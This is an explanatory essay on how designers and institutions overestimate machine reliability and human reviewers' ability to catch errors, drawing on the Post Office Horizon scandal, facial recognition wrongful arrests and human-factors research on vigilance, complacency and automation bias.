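# Neglect of human limitations in the design and deployment of AI systems

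## What it means to neglect human limitations

Neglecting human limitations in AI means building or deploying a system on false assumptions about what people can notice, know, do or endure. Usually these people check the system's output, work with it or live with its decisions. Sometimes they are its builders, who can misjudge how well it will work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have written about the problem since the mid-twentieth century, starting with pilots and air traffic controllers. It now arises wherever software makes or prepares decisions about people, as in welfare offices, courts and hospitals, and also in cars, weapons and chatbots.

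A hypothetical welfare agency buys a program that flags benefit claims that look fraudulent. The agency gives one official 300 flagged files a day to approve, which allows 96 seconds per file in an eight-hour day without breaks. A line at the foot of each letter tells claimants that they may appeal. On paper, the agency has two safeguards, a human decision and a right of appeal.

Its managers may be overestimating the machine's reliability, which is the probability that it performs as required under stated conditions for a stated period or number of cases. The vendor measured its reliability figure on another city's old files, so the figure applies to different conditions. The managers may also be making a different mistake, which is to underestimate human limits by overestimating how many wrong flags an official can spot in 96 seconds and how many claimants can manage an appeal.

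Some arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let N be the number of flagged files a day, e the share of flags that are wrong, c the official's catch rate (the share of the machine's errors that she finds and corrects) and r the share of the remaining wrong decisions that appeals put right. The number of wrong decisions that stand each day is then

N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − r).

With made-up figures and 300 files a day, it comes out like this:

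| Situation | Wrong flags (e) | Catch rate (c) | Repaired on appeal (r) | Wrong decisions that stand, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the managers expect | 5% | 90% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Only the machine is worse than expected | 10% | 90% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Only the people can do less than expected | 5% | 30% | 20% | 8.4 |
| Both | 10% | 30% | 20% | 16.8 |

In the third row, the vendor described the program accurately, but the agency still wrongs 28 times as many people as it expected to. In the second row, the vendor oversold the program, but a reviewer with enough time and a working appeals office catch or correct most of its errors. So either mistake can occur without the other. The mistake in the third row does more harm with these figures, but the one in the second would do more if the program were much worse. The factors multiply whatever the figures are. Here, a doubling of one factor,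 a sevenfold rise in the next and a fourfold rise in the last make a 56-fold increase, or about 4,200 standing errors in a year of 250 working days where the managers expected 75.

### Three limits, four roles

A human limitation is a bound on what people can notice, know, do or endure. Three kinds matter for AI.

Fallibility is the tendency of people to err, including in ways that their working conditions make predictable. By the time she reaches file 280, the official will probably be approving some wrong flags, though nobody can predict which ones. One cause will be automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

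Dependence means that a person or institution can no longer do well without a system. Suppose that after three years the agency has let its fraud investigators go. If the program then fails, or a court forbids it, nobody left at the agency will know how to investigate a case from the beginning.

Vulnerability is exposure to harm that a person cannot easily avert or repair. A claimant without savings who loses a month's rent may lose her flat and be unable to get it back, even if she recovers the money on appeal. Vulnerability needs a separate name because she can suffer this harm without making any error. Philosophers dispute how widely the word should apply. *Vulnerability* (Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, 2013) distinguishes the exposure that all human beings share from the exposure that particular circumstances create.

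These limits affect people in four roles. Designers decide how a system is built or used, and they include the agency's managers as well as the vendor's engineers. Reviewers check the system's output before or after it takes effect. Users rely on that output in their own work or life, like the caseworker who sees a "high risk" mark on her screen when a claimant calls. The fourth role is the person the decision is about. One person can fill several roles. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is the user, the only reviewer, and the person who suffers if the answer is wrong.

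Designers have limitations too, and they work from a picture of a job they seldom do themselves. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call that picture "work-as-imagined" and argue that it will always differ to some extent from "work-as-done". Their example comes from an older study of operating rooms, where anaesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate set-up of new monitoring equipment before each procedure to get a usable screen. The teams came to call this the "normal" screen. A designer who looked in during the operation would have concluded that the equipment worked as intended. Overestimating the machine therefore often reflects the limited foresight of the people who built or bought it.

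Machine learning makes the designer's position harder still. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that even developers often do not know which features of a situation their system relies on, and that users, who are generally different people, know even less. Yet organisations expect those users to compensate for the system's weaknesses.

### Faults, biased data and misuse

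Neglect of human limits is easy to confuse with other problems in AI systems. If the fraud program counts a claimant's wages twice whenever she changes employer, that is a technical fault, and a programmer can fix it in an afternoon. If the vendor trained the program on past investigations, and investigators mostly visited two poor districts, the biased data will make the program flag people from those districts too often. A manager who knows that many flags are wrong but raises the program's sensitivity to meet a savings target is deliberately misusing it.

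None of these problems requires a false belief about what people can do. One test is to imagine them fixed. Even if the fault were repaired, the data balanced and the manager honest, the official still couldn't check 300 files a day, so the neglect would remain.

In practice, these problems occur together. A fault that a rested reviewer would find within a week can go unnoticed for a year if the reviewer is exhausted. Biased data is the clearest example. According to Endsley, people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for evidence around it, so a reviewer whose job is to correct a biased output may confirm it instead. An agency that answers a complaint about bias by saying "an official reviews every case" is assuming that the official will catch the errors that defective data produces.

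### Dividing the work by ability

If people and machines have different weaknesses, the obvious remedy is to give each the work it does better. The classic attempt is also one of the first. In 1950 a group of ten psychologists, working for the board that planned America's future air traffic control, set out to decide which tasks in the system should go to people and which to machines. Their report, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and which human factors researchers still cite, appeared the next year. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the day as follows:

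| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
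| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Several entries on the left are now out of date, since machines can recognise patterns and learn from examples. The authors expected something like this, and wrote that they could not foresee what machines engineers might build. The method has outlasted those entries and, read literally, is to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

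The welfare agency has followed that rule closely. The program sifts thousands of claims, which is routine computation, and a person decides whether an odd-looking claim is really fraud, which takes judgement. The plan fails anyway, because people are good at this judgement when they can investigate a claim with the file, a telephone and an hour, but here the person spends 96 seconds approving a verdict the program has already reached.

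The main objection to the list is that automation changes what people can do. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (the first word stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), argued that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. A list of strengths records what people could do before that change. Critics call the opposing assumption the substitution myth, which *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) describes as the belief that a machine can take over a human function without changing the rest of the system.

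The objection also applies to the arithmetic above, which treated the catch rate c as fixed. In fact, c falls when the queue gets longer, and it may fall when the machine gets better. Endsley summarizes some thirty years of research as the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. If that holds for the fraud program, halving e also lowers c, and the agency benefits less than it would if c stayed fixed. If c fell from 90% to 80%, the share of errors missed would double, which would cancel the gain entirely.

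More of Fitts's work survives this criticism than his critics allow, at least if one reads the whole report. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. They proposed instead that machines monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. They also foresaw that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some manual skill. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, credit the report for this and complain that people cite it far more often than they read it.

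Hollnagel and Dekker's own paper contains a small example. They quote the remark that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself" as Fitts's view, but it comes from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, quoted it in the foreword as the outlook that psychologists were leaving behind in favour of fitting machines to people.

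Still, critics and defenders of the list alike seem to accept one part of the objection to using it as a method. De Winter and Dodou record that Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". But the work still has to be divided. Somebody has to decide whether the program or the official stops a payment, and de Winter and Dodou note that theories of human-machine partnership give no explicit answer to whether a given function should be automated. A recent successor to the list, *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025), sorts tasks by risk and complexity and assigns the AI an autonomous, assisting or adversarial role accordingly. Such a scheme can suggest a first division, but the designer has to watch people do the part it leaves them to find out whether they can.

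### From mistake to moral failing

A hobbyist who trusts a home-made thermostat and overheats his own tomatoes has made an engineering mistake. The welfare agency's case is different because the harm falls on people who did not choose the system and get none of the savings, and because the agency could have known about the limits that caused the harm.

The first point draws on an old idea that power over people who cannot easily protect themselves brings duties towards them. Mackenzie and colleagues trace an influential modern version to the philosopher Robert Goodin, who put duties to protect the vulnerable at the centre of morality. Even someone who gives these duties a less central place can think that an agency which can stop a person's rent money owes her some care about how it does so.

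Designers have been warned about neglecting human limitations since at least 1951, when Viteles complained that engineers had "consistently neglected" the principle of fitting machines to people, largely because they and the scientists who studied operators hardly spoke to one another. Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave her the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little thought for how she will manage them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called automating functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance" automation abuse, a term they applied to designers and managers, not to operators. More recently, the European Union Agency for Railways wrote in *Myths versus facts* that this still happens "too often", though it gave no count.

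The evidence for these warnings varies in strength. In 1951 the claim that people are poor monitors was partly a hypothesis. The report's foreword admitted that readers might dispute it, and the report called for research to test it. By the time Endsley wrote, the evidence included a study of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, in which pilots had struggled to understand what the automation was doing. This is good evidence about cockpits, but the rate at which pilots catch errors can't be applied to welfare officials reading files.

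But the agency can measure this itself instead of borrowing a number. It could put fifty flags it knows are wrong into the official's queue and count how many she sends back, and it could check how many claimants who lost money ever filed an appeal. Designers have less excuse for not understanding the people than for not understanding the machine, because they can test the people, while the machine's workings may be obscure even to its makers. Reliance on human sign-off is still spreading. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. That may work well, depending on how many changes each senior engineer has to review and whether anyone has measured what they catch.

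### The central argument

Put together, these points make an argument that designers are responsible for more than the quality of their machines:

1. In use, the machine errs more often than its designers assume.
2. People catch fewer of its errors than the designers assume.
3. The people harmed can repair less of the damage than the designers assume.
4. The designers could know all this.
5. So the designers are answerable for the resulting harm.

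The first three premises are factual and correspond to e, c and r in the arithmetic. They can be true of one system and false of another, and the argument does not need all of them to be fully true. It still applied to the agency whose vendor told the truth, even though the agency's only false belief was about people. The fourth premise is harder to assess because the relevant knowledge is often divided among several people. The vendor knows the program but has never seen the official's queue, and the manager who set the queue has never seen the test results. Each can honestly say that nobody told them. Whether "could know" includes a duty to ask is an important moral question.

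The conclusion also relies on an unstated principle that people who impose a risk on others must answer for the harm if they could have foreseen and reduced that risk. They owe an explanation and a remedy, but need not bear sole blame. An opponent can accept this principle and still object to the comparison, because tired officials also wronged people when they picked out suspicious claims by hand before the agency bought the program. If the new system wrongs fewer claimants, even though its designers neglected human limitations, they may still owe a remedy to those it harms, but it is much harder to argue that they should not have built it.

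## How the reliability of machines is overestimated

The welfare agency's managers expected 5% of the program's flags to be wrong. They may have been too optimistic even if nobody lied to them, because a vendor's accurate test result can mislead a buyer who thinks it covers more than it does.

### What a reliability claim has to state

A reliability figure holds only under the conditions of its test. A claim such as "our program is 99% accurate" is therefore incomplete without the task, the test conditions, the kind of error and the number of cases.

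The agency wants to know who is committing fraud, but a vendor who tested the program on old investigation files may have measured only how well it predicts whom investigators suspected. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and colleagues (2022) argue that debate about AI often skips the question of whether a system works. People dispute whether a hiring tool is fair or whether the police will abuse a surveillance tool, and both sides assume that the tool does what its maker says. The paper collects cases in which it did not. Some systems were given a task that no system could do, such as telling from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Others were badly engineered, failed once real people used them, or never had the abilities that the seller advertised. Raji and colleagues want regulators to make sellers show that a product works before anyone weighs its benefits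 against its harms.

Their evidence consists of reported failures, so it doesn't show what share of AI products fail. AI has also become far more capable since 2022, and fewer products now fail outright. But a capable system can still be doing the wrong job. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to average people's yearly income over fortnights, and so charged many of them with welfare debts they did not owe.

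A model's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used as much as on the task. Epic, a large American maker of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. That may be fair, but it would mean that the company's figures did not apply to hospitals that had not tuned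 the model.

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system barely works. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was right about 88% of the time overall, but it was wrong for 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

An accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If one claimant in a thousand commits fraud, a program that never flags anybody is 99.9% accurate but useless. A buyer needs two figures: sensitivity, the share of fraudsters the program flags, and specificity, the share of honest claimants it does not flag.

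The number of cases limits what any test can establish. If a program's true error rate is p, its chance of processing n files in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A program that gets 100 test files right in a row could therefore still have an error rate of 3%, and a vendor who claims fewer than one error in a thousand needs about 3,000 files without an error to support the claim. The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of cases the program handles in use. A program that gets 99.9% of letters right has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 letters without a mistake.

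The word "reliable" is confusing because people also use it to mean "consistent", and a machine can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning. Given the same data, ordinary software will usually repeat the same mistake exactly, so an official who recalculates a claimant's debt three times and gets the same figure has done little to check that it is correct.

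### What a flag is worth when fraud is rare

Even a complete claim about reliability can mislead a buyer who forgets how rare the target is. For example, a very good fraud detector, with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, might screen 100,000 people of whom 100 are fraudsters.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
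| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flags are right, or about 9%. The detector makes few mistakes per innocent person, but there are 999 innocent people for every fraudster. In general, if p is the share of fraudsters, the share of flags that are right is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of fraudsters and honest people, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. The figure would fall to about 92% in a population where one person in ten is a fraudster, and to about 9% where one in 1,000 is. An honest test can therefore create a false expectation. A manager who reads "99%" and concludes that 1% of flags will be wrong would be far off in the last population, where about 91% would be wrong. If the official from the welfare agency had to approve 300 of those flags a day, about 273 would concern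 innocent people.

The detector is still useful, because a person it flags is about 90 times as likely to be a fraudster as a person picked at random. That is a good reason to check their file, but not to stop their rent money.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. It was not trained on data, and an engineer could in principle trace each of its faults to particular lines of code. Even so, British courts convicted hundreds of people based on its figures.

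The Post Office introduced the Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Most of its users were sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract. The Post Office expected them to make good any cash missing from their accounts, but Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. One fault is named after Dalmellington, the Scottish town where it came to light in 2015. A screen stayed open after a user had recorded an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed enter again, and the system ended up counting the money four times, which made the branch look £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

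In England and Wales the Post Office could prosecute people itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 from 1999 to 2015, which probably includes cases that other bodies brought. It counts only 90 in the preceding 11 years, so convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. The rise was a good reason to test the software, although it could not by itself rule out that the new system was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden.

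Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010 and repeatedly asked for data that might show its faults. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew that Horizon had faults that sub-postmasters could not see, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

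More than 500 sub-postmasters had to bring a civil case before the system was properly examined. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest. The Post Office is still opposing appeals by people convicted when Capture, an earlier accounting program, was in use. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office's chairman says it is unclear how far those cases relied on Capture, while the government's advisory board on Horizon compensation replies that the convictions are clearly unsafe.

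### The presumption that computers work

A change in the law made the prosecutors' work easier just as Horizon arrived. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had allowed computer documents as evidence only if the party relying on them showed that there was no reasonable ground to think improper use had made them inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change.

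According to Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, the Law Commission asked how a defendant could produce evidence of a computer fault "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would demand very little, and that nobody would be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence that was out of reach. This prediction about how judges, lawyers and defendants would behave was wrong for the sub-postmasters. They could point to a shortfall they could not explain, but the records that might have explained it belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

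It is harder to say how much the presumption itself contributed. According to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by information security researchers at University College London, the Post Office relied on it. But in Misra's trial the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to defend the system, so the jury did hear evidence about its reliability. The Court of Appeal's criticism in 2021 centred on the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Some defendants could probably have rebutted the presumption if they had received full disclosure. Even under the old section 69, a prosecutor hiding known faults might have found a witness to say that the computer was working properly.

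There is a serious case for keeping the presumption. Courts see text messages, emails, medical records and driver-licensing printouts every day, nearly all accurate and most undisputed. If prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, trials would take longer and cost more, and the delay would hurt victims and innocent defendants as well. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), raised this concern about high-volume cases such as driving offences. It proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, and excluding photographs, messages and breathalyser readings.

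Courts see an unrepresentative sample of computer records. Suppose, with made-up figures, that in one year 20 of 10,000 branches lose money to theft and a software fault makes another 20 look short. The accounts are right for 99.8% of branches, yet half of the sub-postmasters under suspicion are innocent. Presuming that computer records are correct can therefore be sensible in general but badly wrong for the few that lead to an accusation. This matters most when the computer's figure is the main evidence that a crime took place.

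Bentham's Gaze suggests a way to keep the cost down. A party would have to justify computer evidence only if the evidence mattered to the case and the other side challenged it on reasonable grounds. That party would first hand over documents that a well-run system already has, such as lists of known bugs, audit reports and change records. An in-depth examination of the system would follow only if those documents showed problems. The proposal asks how a program fails and how often, instead of whether the computer "was working", which has no useful yes-or-no answer for a large program. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a comparable test, Rule 707, which would hold machine output to the reliability standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

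Members of the House of Lords tried to change English law in 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti's first attempt, in February, would have restored section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle for defendants" but feared that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a better case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's evidence.

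Chakrabarti returned on 10 March with a narrower amendment that would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions and that their criminal courts still functioned. The comparison supports his case, but courts in those countries work too differently for it to establish how reform would affect courts in England. The government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot was willing to try the government's approach but said it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

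So far this route has achieved little, and the presumption still stands. On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. It approved draft changes meant to make lawyers comply with existing conditions on hearsay, and sent them to ministers to discuss with the peers. The next amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), are dated 29 June and do not change the part on hearsay.

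### How a lead becomes an identification

Facial recognition is a modern example of the same problem. The software compares a face from a camera with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. If it wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, a search of a million photographs will return about ten strangers, whether or not the culprit is in the database. Police forces that use the software commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead, and a match can be useful when it leads an officer to independent evidence.

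In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told the police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Officers ran a still from security footage through facial recognition, and one of the matches was Trevis Williams. A detective put his photograph in a line-up and the woman picked him. As The New York Times reported that August, she had described a man about five foot six, while Williams is six foot two and was much heavier. Location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time of the incident. The police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

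The photo line-up turned the lead into an identification and seemed to provide a second piece of evidence. But it depended on the first, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage. A witness with a fair memory of the culprit is quite likely to pick a lookalike, so her choice added much less evidence than it would have if the police had suspected him for some other reason. His height and his phone provided evidence independent of the match, and both suggested that he was not the culprit.

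Detroit's police had made a similar mistake in 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams (no relation) over stolen watches. A security contractor who had only seen the video picked him from the line-up. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. These cases show that an instruction to treat matches as leads needs to define what counts as independent evidence. They can't establish how often matches mislead the police, because there is no complete count of searches and their outcomes.

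### Do people distrust machines too much?

A critic could answer that all these cases are misleading, because people's usual mistake is to ignore good machines. This view has experimental support. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants made forecasts such as how well business students had done, judging from their applications. Some first watched a statistical model make these forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both and some neither. All then chose whose forecasts would decide their bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they seemed to hold mistakes against a model more than against a person.

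In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to estimate something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answer. Participants moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The effect weakened when participants chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. National security experts discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their estimates less accurate.

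The two results are compatible, since the people in Logg's basic experiments had not seen the algorithm fail. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) pooled 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for attention to the individual case. Otherwise they tend to prefer the human.

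Accounting software meets both conditions for trust, and a buyer or a judge rarely sees it go wrong. In the Horizon affair, the sub-postmasters distrusted the system because they had watched its figures change for no apparent reason. Most of the investigators and courts that relied on those figures had not seen this happen, and they believed the system. The sub-postmasters' distrust was justified, but it would have been a mistake if Horizon had been as good as the Post Office said. When people see one error and stop using a model that forecasts better than they do, their forecasts get worse. But a demonstration in which nothing goes wrong is an equally poor measure of reliability, and a manager who has seen only the demonstration has little reason to pay for a larger test.

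## How people fail when they check a machine's work

Suppose the welfare agency's official approves a wrong flag. Her attention may have faded after hours of similar files, or wrong flags may be so rare that she no longer expects one. She may be skimming because the program has been right all week. Or she may have seen that the claimant's payslips contradict the flag and accepted the flag anyway. Psychologists have studied these four failures separately. An agency needs to know which one it has, because a rest break helps when attention has faded but probably won't help an official who trusts the program over the payslips.

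### Attention that fades

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies.

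Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and report when it occasionally skipped a step. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. People who watched for up to two hours missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover. Those who rested for half an hour after the first half hour then did as well as they had at the start. In one version, participants also waited for a telephone message, which arrived after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply, so they had not lost the ability to see the skips.

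Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the National Academies chapter puts it at about 10% after half an hour, followed by a slower fall. A 10% loss matters a great deal to a convoy, but it would not ruin the official's catch rate on its own.

Later experiments found that at least half of the decline in detection comes in the first 15 minutes, and that a fast stream of uneventful items makes the decline worse. But in some studies where people watched 6 to 36 sources, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Mackworth's numbers can't be applied directly to the official, because she opens and acts on every file instead of watching a dial.

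### Errors too rare to expect

People can also miss something because it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a wrong file from a right one, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she objects. According to the National Academies chapter, many vigilance studies found that sensitivity held steady during the watch while the criterion became stricter. People reported fewer real signals and raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were.

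A stricter criterion can be perfectly rational. If a share p of the files is wrong, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes down should object only when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by a factor of more than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed error).

If missing an error is as bad as objecting needlessly, and half the files are wrong, any evidence that a file is wrong is enough to justify an objection. If only one file in a hundred is wrong, the evidence has to be 99 times more likely if the file is wrong than if it is right. A reviewer who follows this rule will let many rare errors through, even though she checks as carefully as ever. If her manager disapproves of every objection, a needless one becomes worse for her, and she will let even more errors through.

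### Complacency

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, using a simple flight simulation with 24 adults. A computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults, while participants steered, managed the fuel by hand and had to catch any fault the computer missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9, while for the others it alternated between 14 and 9.

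At first, the groups were about equally good at catching the computer's misses. From the second block on, participants whose computer varied in performance caught more of them, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. Participants whose computer performed steadily continued to catch few. They improved in the last 20 minutes, when the computer stopped catching any faults, but still caught fewer than the other group. The researchers proposed that steady performance leads people to form a fixed opinion of a machine early and stop revising it.

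People were just as likely to notice a fault the computer missed whether it consistently caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block or only 9. This separates complacency from the rarity effect, since people with the worse computer had seven misses to find in each block instead of two. The result is also hard to reconcile with Endsley's automation conundrum, the claim that more reliable automation leaves people less able to step in. But 24 participants are too few to rule out a difference, and a computer that misses an eighth of all faults is much less reliable than the ones pilots use. In later experiments with more realistic reliability, the automation failed only once in three sessions, and people became much worse at monitoring it.

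Participants were also busy. The researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, and they may have done so. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that when people only had to watch the gauges, they detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. Complacency is therefore a greater danger for a caseworker who sees a "high risk" mark while talking to a claimant than for someone whose whole job is to check the marks.

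### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, she follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight task with people who did not. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each handled 100 events, and half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, of which students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) and students with only the instruments missed an average of 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments,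 and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

The researchers had told the students that the instruments were always right but that the aid could be wrong. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. So they already knew that the aid made mistakes, which is all an employer tells staff by reminding them that "the system can make mistakes."

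According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the gap between the groups in the experiment should raise concern about modern cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because they gained more on the events the aid got right than they lost on the others. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how serious the failures are, since handling five more routine events correctly does little good if the pilot misses an engine fire.

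The welfare official sees only the files that the program has flagged, so she can make only commission errors. If the program misses a fraudster, she cannot find the case, however careful she is. When an agency says "an official checks the program's decisions", the official is usually checking for only one kind of mistake.

### Bainbridge's two ironies

The experiments explain why individual reviewers fail. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked why engineers keep creating jobs in which people fail this way. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, where automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and she found ironies in both tasks.

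Engineers install a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is controlling the process well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator, so she can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is hard to see why her judgement should be good enough for that if it was too poor to make the decision.

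Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also doubts the usual remedies for operators' lapses of attention. An operator who has to write down readings every hour can copy the numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If an alarm calls the operator when something goes wrong, somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* adds that people stop using alarms that often go off for nothing. Such false alarms are common when designers forget how rare real emergencies are.

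Bainbridge overstated part of her case. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, a much stronger claim than a 10% decline supports. Checking can also be far easier than doing. The official could never search 100,000 claims for a forged payslip, but if the program points to one, she can ring the employer. Checking is impossible only when her quickest way to check an answer is to work it out again herself and she has to keep up with the machine.

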